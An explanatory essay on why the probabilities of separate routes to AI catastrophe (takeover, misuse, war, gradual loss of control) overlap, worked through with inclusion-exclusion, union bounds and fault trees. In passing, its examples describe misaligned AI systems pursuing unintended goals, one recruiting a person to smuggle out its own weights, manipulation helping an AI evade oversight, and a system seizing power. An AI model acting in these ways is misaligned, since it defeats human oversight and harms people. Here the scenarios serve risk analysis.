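# Double counting when adding up the probabilities of different routes to AI catastrophe

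## How different routes to AI catastrophe can overlap

People who think that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe disagree about how it would happen. Some expect a misaligned AI system, which pursues goals its developers or users did not intend, to seize power. Others worry more about misuse, where people use AI to cause harm, for instance by designing a pathogen. Still others fear a war between states racing to build AI, or a gradual loss of control, in which human influence over society shrinks as AI takes over its functions, without a single decisive event. Each of these is a route, meaning a described way in which AI could lead to catastrophe.

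The total risk of AI catastrophe is the probability that at least one route leads to catastrophe. Adding up the probabilities of the routes gives this total only if no possible future fits the descriptions of two or more routes. Suppose a forecaster gives takeover 6%, misuse 5%, war 4% and gradual loss of control 5%. If no two of these occur in the same future, the total risk is their sum, 20%. If every future with one of the three less likely catastrophes also includes a takeover, the total is 6%. The total can also be anything in between, depending on how the routes overlap. The overlap is the set of possible futures that fit the descriptions of two or more routes. Its size is a joint probability, the probability that two or more routes occur in the same future.

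The habit of adding probabilities comes from a common form of argument. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, a short encyclopedia entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a disjunctive model as one in which any of several conditions is enough for disaster, so the disaster is at least as probable as each condition. In a conjunctive model, disaster requires several conditions together, so it is at most as probable as each of them. The entry's disjunctive example is Nate Soares's argument that any of several conditions could lead to an AI catastrophe. Its conjunctive example is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's model of takeover by power-seeking AI, in which six conditions must all be true.

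A disjunctive argument is hard to refute piecemeal, since a critic who rules out one route has not ruled out the others. The fact that any one route would be enough does not mean that their probabilities can be added, but this is an easy mistake to make. Addition also works well in the cases people know best. Items in a household budget do not overlap, and two unrelated events with a 1% chance each coincide in only one of 10,000 futures, so ignoring the overlap barely changes the total.

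The routes to AI catastrophe, however, are related. According to the EA Forum, both kinds of model are simplifications, and a real disaster might need conditions A and B together, or condition C alone. Most AI routes have a structure like this. Takeover and misuse both need a very capable system and safeguards that fail. Takeover also needs the system to have a goal nobody intended, while misuse needs a person who wants to do harm. Because of the shared conditions, a future with one of these catastrophes is more likely to contain the other.

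### What counts as a catastrophe

Probabilities can be combined only if they concern the same kind of event, and published figures often do not. A September 2026 explainer, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists several people's values of "p(doom)", an informal term for someone's best guess at the chance that AI ends in disaster. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99.99%, Elon Musk at around 20%, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10% to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome". Axios adds that some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Some of the spread between the figures may therefore come from people estimating the chances of different events.

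Scholarly definitions differ as well. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines a catastrophe as widespread and significant harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global order, and treats existential risk, which threatens humanity's long-term potential, as a subset. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) covers only extinction or an unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive. Some forecasting studies use a threshold between these, the death of at least 10% of the world's population (roughly 800 million people today). An AI-designed pathogen that killed 20 million people would be a catastrophe by Chin's definition but would fall far short of both the 10% threshold and extinction. A permanent loss of human control might kill nobody at first and still count as existential.

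Estimates that define catastrophe differently can't be meaningfully added. Suppose one estimate puts the probability of misuse that kills several million people at 8%, and another puts the probability of an AI takeover that ends in extinction at 3%. The sum, 11%, is not the probability of extinction, because humanity survives in most of the misuse scenarios. Nor is it the probability of a catastrophe that kills at least several million people, because it leaves out takeovers that kill millions but not everyone. Subtracting an overlap does not fix this. The forecaster has to estimate both probabilities again using the same threshold for deaths. Similarly, a probability for the next decade can't be meaningfully added to one for the whole century.

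The word "risk" causes a related confusion. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses of it in the literature: an unwanted event, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by the size of the loss. In the last sense, a 1% chance of bad medical advice that costs $500,000 is a "risk" of $5,000. A list of "AI risks" may mix causes ("insufficient testing") with events ("war"). If someone assigns a probability to each item and adds them up, the total includes both causes and their effects.

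### Three kinds of overlap

Even with one agreed threshold, a single future can fit two routes. This happens in different ways, and they call for different corrections.

**One event can be both misuse and misalignment.** A terrorist group obtains an AI system and tells it to design a pathogen that will strike one city. Training has left the system with a goal that people stand in the way of, so it designs a pathogen that spreads around the world and kills hundreds of millions. This is misuse because people deliberately used an AI system to cause harm. It is also misalignment because the system pursued a goal that neither its developers nor its users intended. In a list that has separate entries for misuse and misalignment, this one outbreak falls under both.

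Misuse and misalignment can also overlap when the AI system takes the initiative. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a misaligned system that recruits a malicious person to help smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and calls this a combination of misuse and misalignment. Axios names two broad paths to catastrophe, humans weaponising AI and humans losing control of it, but illustrates the second with a rogue system that develops biological or chemical weapons for "nefarious actors".

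Sometimes two risks overlap only when people use their labels without the definitions. Chin lists chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks as one risk and a sudden loss of control to AI as another. In the scenario for sudden loss of control, a superintelligent system creates bioweapons, builds drones and wipes out humanity. Readers can tell the two risks apart because Chin specifies human attackers for the first. But a forecaster asked only "how likely is a biological catastrophe from AI?" has no reason to exclude bioweapons made by a superintelligent system.

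**One route causes another.** Over twenty years, the governments of two rival states might hand budgets, intelligence work and military planning to AI systems, while officials lose the skill to check the results. A border incident could then escalate within hours and lead to nuclear war, because nobody in either capital is able to overrule the systems' recommendations. In this case, gradual loss of control leads to war, so a forecaster who considers each route separately will count the same future under both.

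Kasirzadeh tells a longer story of this type, set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens everywhere. Hackers have turned household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Blackouts then leave billions of people without electricity. Markets collapse, riots break out, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars in which states or armed groups may use AI without legal restraint. A typical list of routes to catastrophe would have separate entries for slow erosion, malicious cyberattack and war. Kasirzadeh argues that each disruption looks survivable in isolation and only the combination destroys civilisation. If that is right, the story's risks can't be added as if they were three separate routes.

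The amount of this overlap depends on how much a route must contribute before it counts as having "led to" the catastrophe. Chin treats war that follows from an international race to build AI as a second-order effect, meaning it arises from the consequences of AI development and not directly from anything an AI system does. A strict forecaster would leave a war out of the AI total if the race had only worsened relations between two states that were already close to fighting. A lenient forecaster would include it, and would also count the race as a contributor in many takeover scenarios, where haste led a developer to skip safety tests.

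**Two separate catastrophes can occur in one history.** Suppose criminals use an AI system to make a pathogen in 2035, and it kills a tenth of humanity. The survivors rebuild, but in 2070 a misaligned system with no connection to the earlier attack takes control of the world's governments and kills another tenth. Misuse and misalignment have each led to a catastrophe, and these are two separate events rather than two descriptions of the same one.

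For this history, the sum of the probabilities can be read as the expected number of catastrophes, and the history counts twice because it contains two. The sum still overstates the total risk, because this history should count only once toward the probability of at least one catastrophe. When one event fits two descriptions, or one route causes another, the sum gives the expected number of entries on the list that come true, rather than the expected number of catastrophes.

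Whether more than one catastrophe can happen in the same future depends on how "catastrophe" is defined. If the threshold is several million deaths, many could happen in a century. Extinction can happen only once, so an early extinction rules out every later one, a situation statisticians call competing risks. A forecaster who switches from "catastrophe" to "extinction" therefore changes how much the routes overlap as well as the probability of each.

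A real catastrophe may combine all of these kinds of overlap. Chin uses the word "polycrisis" for several risks that play out at once, and gives the example of an AI race that ends with an authoritarian government using AI to hack autonomous weapons. In that example the race causes the cyberattack. The word would also apply if the two had merely coincided, so a forecaster can't tell from the word alone how to count them.

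### Overlap is not correlation

Overlap is easy to confuse with correlation. Two routes overlap if some futures contain both. They are correlated if one is more or less likely in futures that contain the other. Unrelated routes still overlap a little, by coincidence. Routes that can never occur together have no overlap, but they are strongly negatively correlated because each rules out the other.

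As an invented example, suppose misuse and misalignment each have a 7% chance of leading to catastrophe. If the two routes are independent, both lead to catastrophe in 0.49% of futures. Now suppose developers rush in half of futures and take care in the other half. Each route has a 12% chance when developers rush and a 2% chance when they take care, and the routes are otherwise independent. Each route still has a 7% chance on average, but the chance of both rises to 0.74%.

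Conditions that make one route more likely can also make another less likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques, meaning methods to make a system pursue the goals people give it, plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, but they hold that alignment without this side effect is possible in principle. The risk might increase because a system that reliably does what it is told is also more useful to a murderer. Suppose misuse has a 12% chance and misalignment a 2% chance in half of the futures, and the figures are swapped in the other half. The probability of both then falls to 0.24%.

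The sum is 14% in all of these cases. Subtracting the joint probability, as the inclusion-exclusion formula requires, gives a total risk between 13.26% and 13.76%. At probabilities this low, correlation through shared background conditions barely changes the total. If instead half of all misuse catastrophes also involve a misaligned system that makes the outcome worse, the joint probability is 3.5% and the total is 10.5%. So the large errors, at least for small probabilities, come from counting one event under two descriptions and from routes that cause each other. Correlation matters far more for a forecaster who thinks each route is more likely than not.

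The choice of definition can also remove an overlap without removing the correlation. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung write about the misuse of aligned systems. If misuse is defined that way, no single system can be both misused and misaligned. But the same future could still include an aligned system that a terrorist misuses and a misaligned system in another company's data centre that takes over.

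### Why the usual lists overlap

Events with two descriptions are common because the familiar labels answer different questions.

| What the label sorts by | Question | Typical labels |
|---|---|---|
| Human intent | Did a person mean to cause harm? | Misuse, accident |
| The system's goals | Did the system pursue a goal nobody intended? | Misalignment |
| Means | What did the damage? | War, pathogen, cyberattack |
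| Pace | How quickly did it happen? | Sudden takeover, gradual loss of control |

A list that contains misuse, misalignment, war and gradual loss of control takes one label from each row. These labels can overlap, just as a car can be red, diesel and fast. The terrorists' pathogen from the earlier story already has a place in three rows. It would also have a place in the fourth if the attack succeeded because health agencies had spent years handing disease surveillance to AI systems that no official could check. Even within one row the labels can be unclear, and researchers dispute where accident ends and misuse begins.

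Most of the recent taxonomies warn that their categories can overlap. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks, mainly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. They write that this is not a categorisation, since the areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has nearly the same disclaimer for its three categories: misuse, malfunctions (systems that fail or behave in unexpected and harmful ways) and systemic risks from widespread deployment. The newest of these lists, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), is from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. It sorts risks by impact into five areas: misuse and crime, the integrity of information, critical systems, social cognition and structure, and catastrophic and existential risks. It notes that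 the areas are not independent and that a single incident often involves several.

These warnings understate the difficulty in places. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a case where the user intentionally instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. They define misalignment as a case where the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, but they count harm as "knowingly" caused if it comes from some factor in the system or its training that the designers would not endorse. If a chatbot helps a hacker break into a power station because its training left it open to a cleverly worded request, that is misuse, and on a literal reading it appears to be misalignment too. If so, a good part of ordinary misuse falls under both headings, even when no system has gone rogue.

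Other pairs in the same list do exclude each other. Shah and colleagues define a mistake as harm that the system did not know its outputs would lead to, so the same harm cannot be both a mistake and misalignment. Structural risks are harms from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems that changing one person's behaviour, or one system's alignment or safety controls, would not have prevented. This definition excludes any catastrophe that one well-behaved person or machine would have averted. Because the overlap varies between pairs, a single discount on the whole sum would not correct for it.

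Manipulation falls under all three risk categories in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The report discusses it under malicious use, where criminals use AI-generated content to trick people out of money and political actors use it to spread extremist views. But apps that companies tune for user engagement can also foster unintended psychological dependence. Manipulative content can also erode public trust in information, which is a systemic effect, and it could help an AI system evade human oversight, which falls under loss of control, a type of malfunction.

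The World Internet Conference's five risk areas have a different fault. Four of them name a kind of impact or activity, but the fifth, catastrophic and existential risks, names a degree of severity. Access to dangerous knowledge appears under misuse, and the spread of dangerous capabilities appears under catastrophic risks. A small AI-assisted biological attack therefore counts only as misuse, while one large enough to matter for an estimate of catastrophe falls under both areas. The same report excludes military uses of AI, so a war between AI-equipped armies, a standard entry in other lists, has no clear place in this one.

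More axes do not cure the problem by themselves. Chin describes risks on seven:

- intent (intentional or not)
- competency (the system succeeds at something harmful, or fails at something useful)
- entity (humans, AI, or both)
- polarity (one agent or many)
- linearity (a direct causal path, or one with feedback and cascades)
- reach (harm to those involved, or to outsiders)
- order (a direct effect, or an effect of an effect)

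These values allow 192 combinations, and a list with one line for each would have no overlap. Chin instead describes six well-known risks and writes "variable" wherever a risk has no fixed value. Cyber offence is variable on the entity axis, since an attack could in theory run without any human involvement, and sudden loss of control is variable on intent. A deliberate cyberattack by an AI system acting alone therefore matches both profiles on all seven axes. A human cyberattack also fully matches the profile of a biological or chemical attack, because the two differ in means, which is not one of the seven axes. Chin chose the six risks so that each has a distinct combination of entries, but the profiles can still overlap. Chin assigns no probabilities and so does not need the risks to be mutually exclusive.

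Even two labels from the same row of the table can overlap. Kasirzadeh divides existential risk from AI into a decisive type, which is an abrupt large-scale event, and an accumulative type, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. The definition of the accumulative type sets no limit on the size of the trigger. If a superintelligent system seizes power in a society that years of fraud, unemployment and distrust have left unable to resist, there is both an abrupt event and a long build-up. Kasirzadeh also distinguishes the types by causal structure, with one all-connected system on one side and many partly connected systems on the other, and leaves open whether there are more types.

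Overlap also arises when a forecaster combines figures from several taxonomies, because each divides risks differently. In a survey of existing frameworks, the World Internet Conference notes that the European Union's AI Act classifies applications by level of risk, that China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 distinguishes endogenous, application and derivative risks, and that some AI companies work from their models' capabilities. "Cyber capability" in a company's framework and "malicious use" in a government's cover largely the same futures.

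Shah and colleagues group harms that call for similar defences, and they expect that a scenario in two areas will mostly need the defences from each. Overlap is harmless and even useful for that purpose, but it leads to double counting when somebody assigns a probability to each area and adds them up. Gaps in the list have the opposite effect and make the total too low. Shah and colleagues define both misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, so a developer who builds an obedient system in order to seize power fits neither, and a sum over the two would miss that scenario. Adding probabilities requires a list built for the purpose, such as the decision tree of the AI researchers Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, where each case follows only one branch at each question.

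## Calculating the chance that at least one route happens

A forecaster can still get a correct total from overlapping routes by estimating the probabilities of the overlaps as well as the routes, then subtracting the extra counts from the sum. The formula for this is called inclusion-exclusion.

Suppose a forecaster considers three routes over the same period and with the same threshold for catastrophe. Takeover by a misaligned system (A) leads to catastrophe in 12% of futures, misuse (B) in 8% and war (C) in 6%. Takeover and misuse both lead to catastrophe in 3% of futures, takeover and war in 1%, and misuse and war in 2%. Each of these overlaps includes the 0.5% of futures in which all three routes lead to catastrophe.

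### From two routes to any number

Start with takeover and misuse. Adding 12% and 8% counts the futures with both catastrophes twice, so the forecaster subtracts them once:

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 12% + 8% − 3% = 17%

To bring in war, treat "A or B" as a single event and apply the same formula to it and C. War overlaps with this event in 1% + 2% − 0.5% = 2.5% of futures, because adding the 1% and the 2% counts the futures with all three catastrophes twice. The total is therefore 17% + 6% − 2.5% = 20.5%. Written out in full, with AB standing for "A and B in the same future", the formula for three routes is:

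P(A or B or C) = P(A) + P(B) + P(C) − P(AB) − P(AC) − P(BC) + P(ABC)

With the example's figures, this is 26% − 6% + 0.5% = 20.5%. The 26% counts a future with all three catastrophes three times, and the 6% for the pairs subtracts it three times, so the 0.5% has to be added to count it once.

For any number of routes, the forecaster adds the probability of each route, subtracts the probability that both routes in each pair happen, adds the probability that all three routes in each triple happen, subtracts the probability that all four in each set of four happen, and so on. This counts every future with at least one catastrophe exactly once. For instance, a future in which four routes happen is added four times as single routes, subtracted six times as pairs, added four times as triples and subtracted once as a set of four, which gives 4 − 6 + 4 − 1 = 1.

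The formula always counts such a future exactly once, because all but one of the counts cancel. If takeover is one of the routes in that future, each combination of its routes that lacks takeover can be paired with the same combination plus takeover. One of the two has an odd number of routes and the other an even number, so they have opposite signs and cancel. Only takeover by itself is left to be counted, because its partner would be the empty combination, which is not in the formula.

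The formula soon requires more estimates than a forecaster can realistically supply. For six routes it has 63 terms: 6 for single routes, 15 for pairs, 20 for triples, 15 for sets of four, 6 for sets of five and 1 for all six together. In general, n routes require 2ⁿ − 1 terms, so ten routes require 1,023. Models such as fault trees and Bayesian networks, which trace routes back to shared events, can calculate overlaps that a forecaster would otherwise have to guess.

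With only a few routes, conditional questions make the overlap easier to guess. The forecaster can ask what share of the futures with a takeover catastrophe also contain a misuse catastrophe. If the answer is a quarter, the overlap is 25% of 12%, or 3%. The forecaster can then check the reverse share, since a 3% overlap implies that 37.5% of the futures with a misuse catastrophe also contain a takeover catastrophe. A forecaster who finds that share absurd needs to change at least one of the figures.

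### The seven cells

Three routes divide the catastrophic futures into seven cells, according to which of the catastrophes occur.

| Catastrophes in the future | Calculation (%) | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover only | 12 − 3 − 1 + 0.5 | 8.5% |
| Misuse only | 8 − 3 − 2 + 0.5 | 3.5% |
| War only | 6 − 1 − 2 + 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Takeover and misuse, no war | 3 − 0.5 | 2.5% |
| Takeover and war, no misuse | 1 − 0.5 | 0.5% |
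| Misuse and war, no takeover | 2 − 0.5 | 1.5% |
| All three | estimated directly | 0.5% |
| **At least one** | sum of the cells | **20.5%** |

No future belongs to two cells, so the forecaster can add the cells' probabilities. The table also shows where the sum of 26% comes from. Exactly one catastrophe occurs in 15.5% of futures, exactly two occur in 4.5%, and all three occur in 0.5%. The sum counts the second group twice and the third group three times, which gives 15.5% + 9% + 1.5% = 26%.

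Calculating the cells can also reveal inconsistent estimates. If the forecaster had put the overlap of takeover and misuse at 7% and changed nothing else, the cell for misuse alone would be 8 − 7 − 2 + 0.5 = −0.5%. A probability can't be negative, so those estimates can't all be right, even though each looks reasonable by itself.

The cells also matter for decisions. If a safeguard prevented every takeover and changed nothing else, the total risk would fall by 8.5 percentage points rather than 12, because in 3.5% of futures the safeguard would prevent a takeover but misuse or war would still lead to catastrophe.

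### Limits on the total when the overlaps are unknown

If a forecaster knows only each route's probability, the chance that at least one route happens can still be limited to a range. It lies between the largest single probability and the sum of them all, which are 12% and 26% in this example. If the sum is more than 100%, the upper limit is 100%.

Yang, Alajaji and Takahara (2017) point out in *A Short Survey on Bounding the Union Probability using Partial Information* that these are the best possible limits when only each route's own probability is known. The true chance that at least one route happens can equal either limit, depending on how the routes overlap. Someone who knows only the sum has a weaker lower limit, which for three routes is a third of the sum, or 8.7%.

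Estimates of the pairwise overlaps narrow the range a great deal. If the forecaster stops the inclusion-exclusion formula after subtracting the pairs, the result is 26% − 6% = 20%. By the Bonferroni inequality, this is always a lower limit on the chance that at least one route happens. The shortened formula counts a future with one catastrophe once, a future with two once (2 − 1), a future with three zero times (3 − 3), and a future with four minus two times (4 − 6). Since it counts no future more than once, the result can't be too high.

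The pairs also give an upper limit. The probability of all three catastrophes happening can't exceed that of the rarest pair, which is 1%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is at most 20% + 1% = 21%. The forecaster therefore knows that this chance is between 20% and 21% without having to estimate the triple overlap.

With more routes, the Bonferroni limit can become useless. Suppose six routes each have a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe, and either all of them do or none do. The true total is 10%, but the six probabilities add up to 60% and those of the fifteen pairs add up to 150%, so the formula gives −90%. Yang and colleagues review better lower limits that use the same two sums. A simple one divides the square of the first sum by the first sum plus twice the second. For the six routes, this gives 0.36 / 3.6 = 10%, the true total, but in the three-route example it gives only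 17.8%. The Dawson–Sankoff bound has a longer formula and is the best possible lower limit from these two sums. It gives 10% for the six routes and 20% for the three.

An upper limit takes fewer estimates. The forecaster puts the routes in some order, subtracts from each route after the first its overlap with one earlier route, and adds up the results. In the example this gives 12% + (8% − 3%) + (6% − 2%) = 21%. With six routes, this takes five overlaps instead of fifteen. The Hunter bound, which Yang and colleagues also cover, uses the overlaps that give the lowest such limit.

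*Improved Bounds on the Probability of a Union* (Adler, Karp and Ross, 2025) gets its strongest results from the individual overlaps, which contain more information than their sums. It also puts limits on the probability that at least two events occur, or at least three, and so on. In the example, at least two of the catastrophes occur in 5% of futures.

### What independence assumes

Many people fill the gap with an assumption instead. If the routes are independent, so that the occurrence of one does not change the chance of another, the probability of escaping all of them is the product of the probabilities of escaping each. The total is then:

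1 − (0.88 × 0.92 × 0.94) = 23.9%

This is 3.4 percentage points above the true total, because assuming independence makes the overlaps too small. The assumption implies that takeover and misuse coincide in 0.96% of futures, but the forecaster estimated 3%. For misuse and war, it implies 0.48% instead of 2%.

In the example the routes are positively dependent, meaning that a future with one catastrophe is more likely to have another. The catastrophes therefore cluster. Since each route keeps the same probability overall, a larger share of futures must have none. Where no takeover catastrophe occurs, misuse has a 5.7% chance of leading to one, down from 8%. Where neither occurs, war has a 4.2% chance, down from 6%. The chance of escaping all three is thus 0.88 × 0.943 × 0.958, or 79.5%, compared with 76.1% under independence. (With more than two routes, a positive correlation within every pair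 does not quite guarantee a lower total, since the triple overlap matters as well.)

The philosopher Toby Ord, who discusses how risks combine in *The Precipice* (2020), expects "some positive correlation between most pairs of risks". *Open questions in chapter 6 of The Precipice*, a set of reading notes, quotes this expectation and questions whether it is justified and whether anyone can estimate such correlations reliably. Misuse and misalignment may be an exception if, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue, alignment work can reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse.

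The same notes describe a check that Ord recommends, which is to calculate the total assuming that the risks are independent, fully correlated and fully anti-correlated, and then compare the results. In the example, the totals are 23.9%, 12% and 26% respectively. The total under independence is therefore near the top of the range, since positive dependence could lower it by almost 12 points and negative dependence could raise it by only about two.

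### Belief and Plausibility

A forecaster who does not know how much the routes overlap faces ignorance, which is different from the randomness of a dice roll. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a May 2026 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), addresses this difference and recommends two measures alongside probability. Belief is the strength of the evidence for a claim, and Plausibility is what remains after subtracting the strength of the evidence against it from 1. In the brief's example, you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Your Belief that a star will come up is 1/6, because only one side certainly has a star, and the Plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank sides are ruled out.

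Lohn's method concerns a single hypothesis, that a catastrophe will occur, and divides each expert's view into certainty that it will, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The "overlap" in Lohn's calculations is the agreement between two experts about this hypothesis. The method doesn't treat takeover and misuse as separate hypotheses that could both be true, so 12% and 26% are not the Belief and Plausibility of an AI catastrophe.

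Lohn combines the opinions of two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest. Their combined Belief is 32%, which is what the inclusion-exclusion formula gives for two independent events (15% + 20% − 3%). The events here are that the first expert's evidence is sound and that the second's is. Applying the formula to the probabilities of two routes would assume that the routes are independent, which is in doubt. For experts who have read the same articles, Lohn suggests logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. That would not work for routes, since an average of 12%, 8% and 6% is lower than the 12% chance of takeover alone.

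An analyst could also apply Dempster–Shafer theory, the mathematics behind the brief, to the separate cells, for example by assigning 12% to "takeover, with or without the others" without specifying how that 12% divides among them. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues (2004) review methods for setting limits on a result when analysts have incomplete information about dependence, in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis*. Their report, for Sandia National Laboratories, is closer to what a forecaster with overlapping routes needs.

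### Does the error matter?

Some people who work on existential risk think that adding the probabilities is good enough in practice. The question came up after a related experiment. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide an imaginary $100 million among projects against three independent disasters, to minimise the chance that at least one of them occurs. The researchers argue that this chance is what matters for existential risks, because once one such catastrophe has happened, it matters much less which others do.

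Because the overall chance of survival is a product, the value of reducing one risk depends on the others. Suppose humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another. Raising the 4% to 9% increases the chance of surviving both from 1.6% to 3.6%, while raising the 40% to 80% increases it only to 3.2%. In two experiments by Elga and colleagues, the 2,072 participants spread money too evenly across disasters and gave too little to those that humanity was least likely to survive. They did no better when the researchers worked out the relevant ratios for them. The researchers suggest showing decision makers whole spending plans, each labelled with its effect on the overall risk.

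When Elga posted the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, Vasco Grilo objected that real extinction risks are nothing like this. Grilo thinks the chance of surviving the near term is close to 100%, in which case we can simply add up the reductions in separate risks. Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when all risks are close to zero, and noted that Ord says the same in an appendix to *The Precipice*. Grilo replied that 10% is already low enough. Elga then considered two risks, one that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving and another that it has a 99% chance of surviving. A small increase in the first chance does 10% more good than an equal increase in the second. If the first chance is 80% instead, increasing it does about 24% more good. Elga concluded that the difference is modest as long as each survival probability is above 90%.

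Both were discussing small changes to independent risks, and their conclusion does not fully apply to totals. One reason is that the error from adding depends on the number of routes as well as the size of each. If independent routes add up to 20%, the error is always below 2 percentage points. If they add up to 60%, it can reach nearly 15 points when there are many small routes.

| Route probabilities | Sum | Total if independent | Error from adding |
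|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2%, 0.8%, 0.6% | 2.6% | 2.58% | 0.02 points |
| 12%, 8%, 6% | 26% | 23.9% | 2.1 points |
| Six routes at 10% each | 60% | 46.9% | 13.1 points |
| 40%, 35%, 30% | 105% | 72.7% | 32.3 points |

None of the six routes exceeds Grilo's 10%, yet adding them overstates the total by more than a quarter.

The independence assumption is the more serious limitation. If every figure in the original example is divided by ten, including the overlaps, the routes add up to 2.6% and the true total is 2.05%. The sum is only about half a percentage point too high, but it is still 27% larger than the total. Low probabilities make coincidences rare, but they don't reduce the proportion of overlap that arises because one event fits two descriptions or one route causes another. If a quarter of takeover catastrophes also involve misuse, that share stays the same whether takeover has a 12% chance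 or a 1.2% chance.

The poor quality of the estimates is a fair reason not to report totals to a decimal place, but a weaker reason to ignore a 27% overstatement from overlap. Bad guesses can be too high or too low, whereas adding overlapping routes can only push the total up. The estimates do vary widely. Lohn cites a study in which one group of forecasters put the risk of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 0.1% and another at 25%. *A critique of The Precipice*, by four participants in a programme that invites criticism of influential texts, describes the mathematics for combining risks in Ord's book as very solid but doubts that the probabilities are reliable enough to guide decisions.

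Adding the probabilities produces a large error for people who think catastrophe is likely. If three routes have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 30%, the sum is 105%, which is impossible. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 72.7%, but that could be far off if they aren't. Suppose catastrophe is possible only in the half of futures where AI systems far surpass human abilities, and that in those futures the routes are independent, with probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%. Each route's overall probability is unchanged, but the chance that at least one happens is now 48.8%. The three overall probabilities aren't enough to calculate this chance, because they are consistent with any value from 40% to 100%.

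## Fault trees and Bayesian networks

Three route probabilities are consistent with such a wide range of totals because they don't show what the routes have in common. Engineers who assess nuclear plants and spacecraft add this information by breaking each route down into the events it needs. If two routes need the same event, the calculation treats it as a single event, so the overlap follows from the model's structure.

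Suppose two routes to catastrophe both require thieves to steal the weights of a powerful AI model, and the chance of such a theft is 10%. If the thieves succeed, there is a 50% chance that they cause a catastrophe by using the model to create a pathogen, and a 40% chance that they cause one by using it to attack power grids. Once the weights are stolen, the two attacks succeed or fail independently. The overall chance of catastrophe is therefore 5% through the pathogen route and 4% through the grid route.

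| Method | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Add the routes | 5% + 4% | 9% |
| Treat the routes as independent | 1 − (0.95 × 0.96) | 8.8% |
| Count the theft once | 10% × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6) | **7%** |

One theft makes both attacks possible, so both succeed in 10% × 50% × 40% = 2% of futures. Treating the routes as independent barely improves on adding them, because it puts this overlap at only 5% × 4% = 0.2%, as if each route needed its own theft. News of a successful pathogen attack would raise the chance of a grid catastrophe from 4% to 40%, because it would show that thieves have the weights.

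The 7% still assumes that the attacks are independent once the theft has happened. If the grid attack succeeded only in cases where the pathogen attack did too, the total would be 5%. If the two never succeeded together, it would be 9%. A modeller who suspects such a link can add another shared event, such as the thieves being competent.

### Gates and cut sets

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with an unwanted outcome, the top event, and works down to its causes. Gates connect the levels. The event above an OR gate happens if at least one of the events below it happens, while the event above an AND gate happens only if all of them do. Only the events at the bottom, called basic events, need to be given probabilities. In the example, an AND gate joins the theft to an OR gate, which has the two attacks below it.

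*Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, shows that the same tree can take another form. An OR gate at the top joins two AND gates, one for "theft and pathogen attack" and one for "theft and grid attack". The theft now appears twice, but the two trees are equivalent because, in logic, "theft and theft" is the same as "theft". Drawing an event twice is therefore harmless as long as the calculation treats both appearances as the same event.

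An analyst can easily lose track of this in a large tree. NASA's later version of the manual, *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), recommends agreeing on a naming scheme in advance so that nobody accidentally gives one basic event two names. In an AI risk model, one team might enter "weights stolen" under misuse while another enters "security breach at the developer" under cyberattack. If both mean the same theft but the software treats them as independent events, it will calculate 8.8% instead of 7%.

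To find dangerous combinations of events, engineers look for minimal cut sets, which Vesely and colleagues define as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event if they all occur. In their simplest example, two pumps supply water to a reactor through one valve. The water stops if the valve fails closed or both pumps fail, so the minimal cut sets are "valve" and "pump 1 and pump 2". The combination "valve and pump 1" also stops the water, but it is not minimal because the valve alone is enough. The theft example has two minimal cut sets, "theft and pathogen attack" and "theft and grid attack".

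### The rare-event approximation

Engineers often estimate the chance of the top event with the rare-event approximation, which adds up the probabilities of the minimal cut sets and ignores the possibility that two of them occur together. If the valve has a 1% chance of failing, each pump has a 5% chance, and the failures are independent, the cut sets have probabilities of 1% and 0.25%. These add up to 1.25%, and the exact answer is 1.2475%.

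According to Vesely and colleagues, the approximation is generally within 10% of the true value when that value is below 0.1, and any error makes the estimate too high. A safety engineer can usually accept an overestimate. But a low total does not guarantee accuracy. In the theft example, the true value is 7% and the cut sets add up to 9%, which is 29% too high.

Stamatelatos and colleagues consider the approximation accurate when the basic events have probabilities below 10%. The attacks in the example don't meet this condition, since their probabilities are 50% and 40%. If these were 5% and 4%, the cut sets would add up to 0.9% and the true total would be 0.88%.

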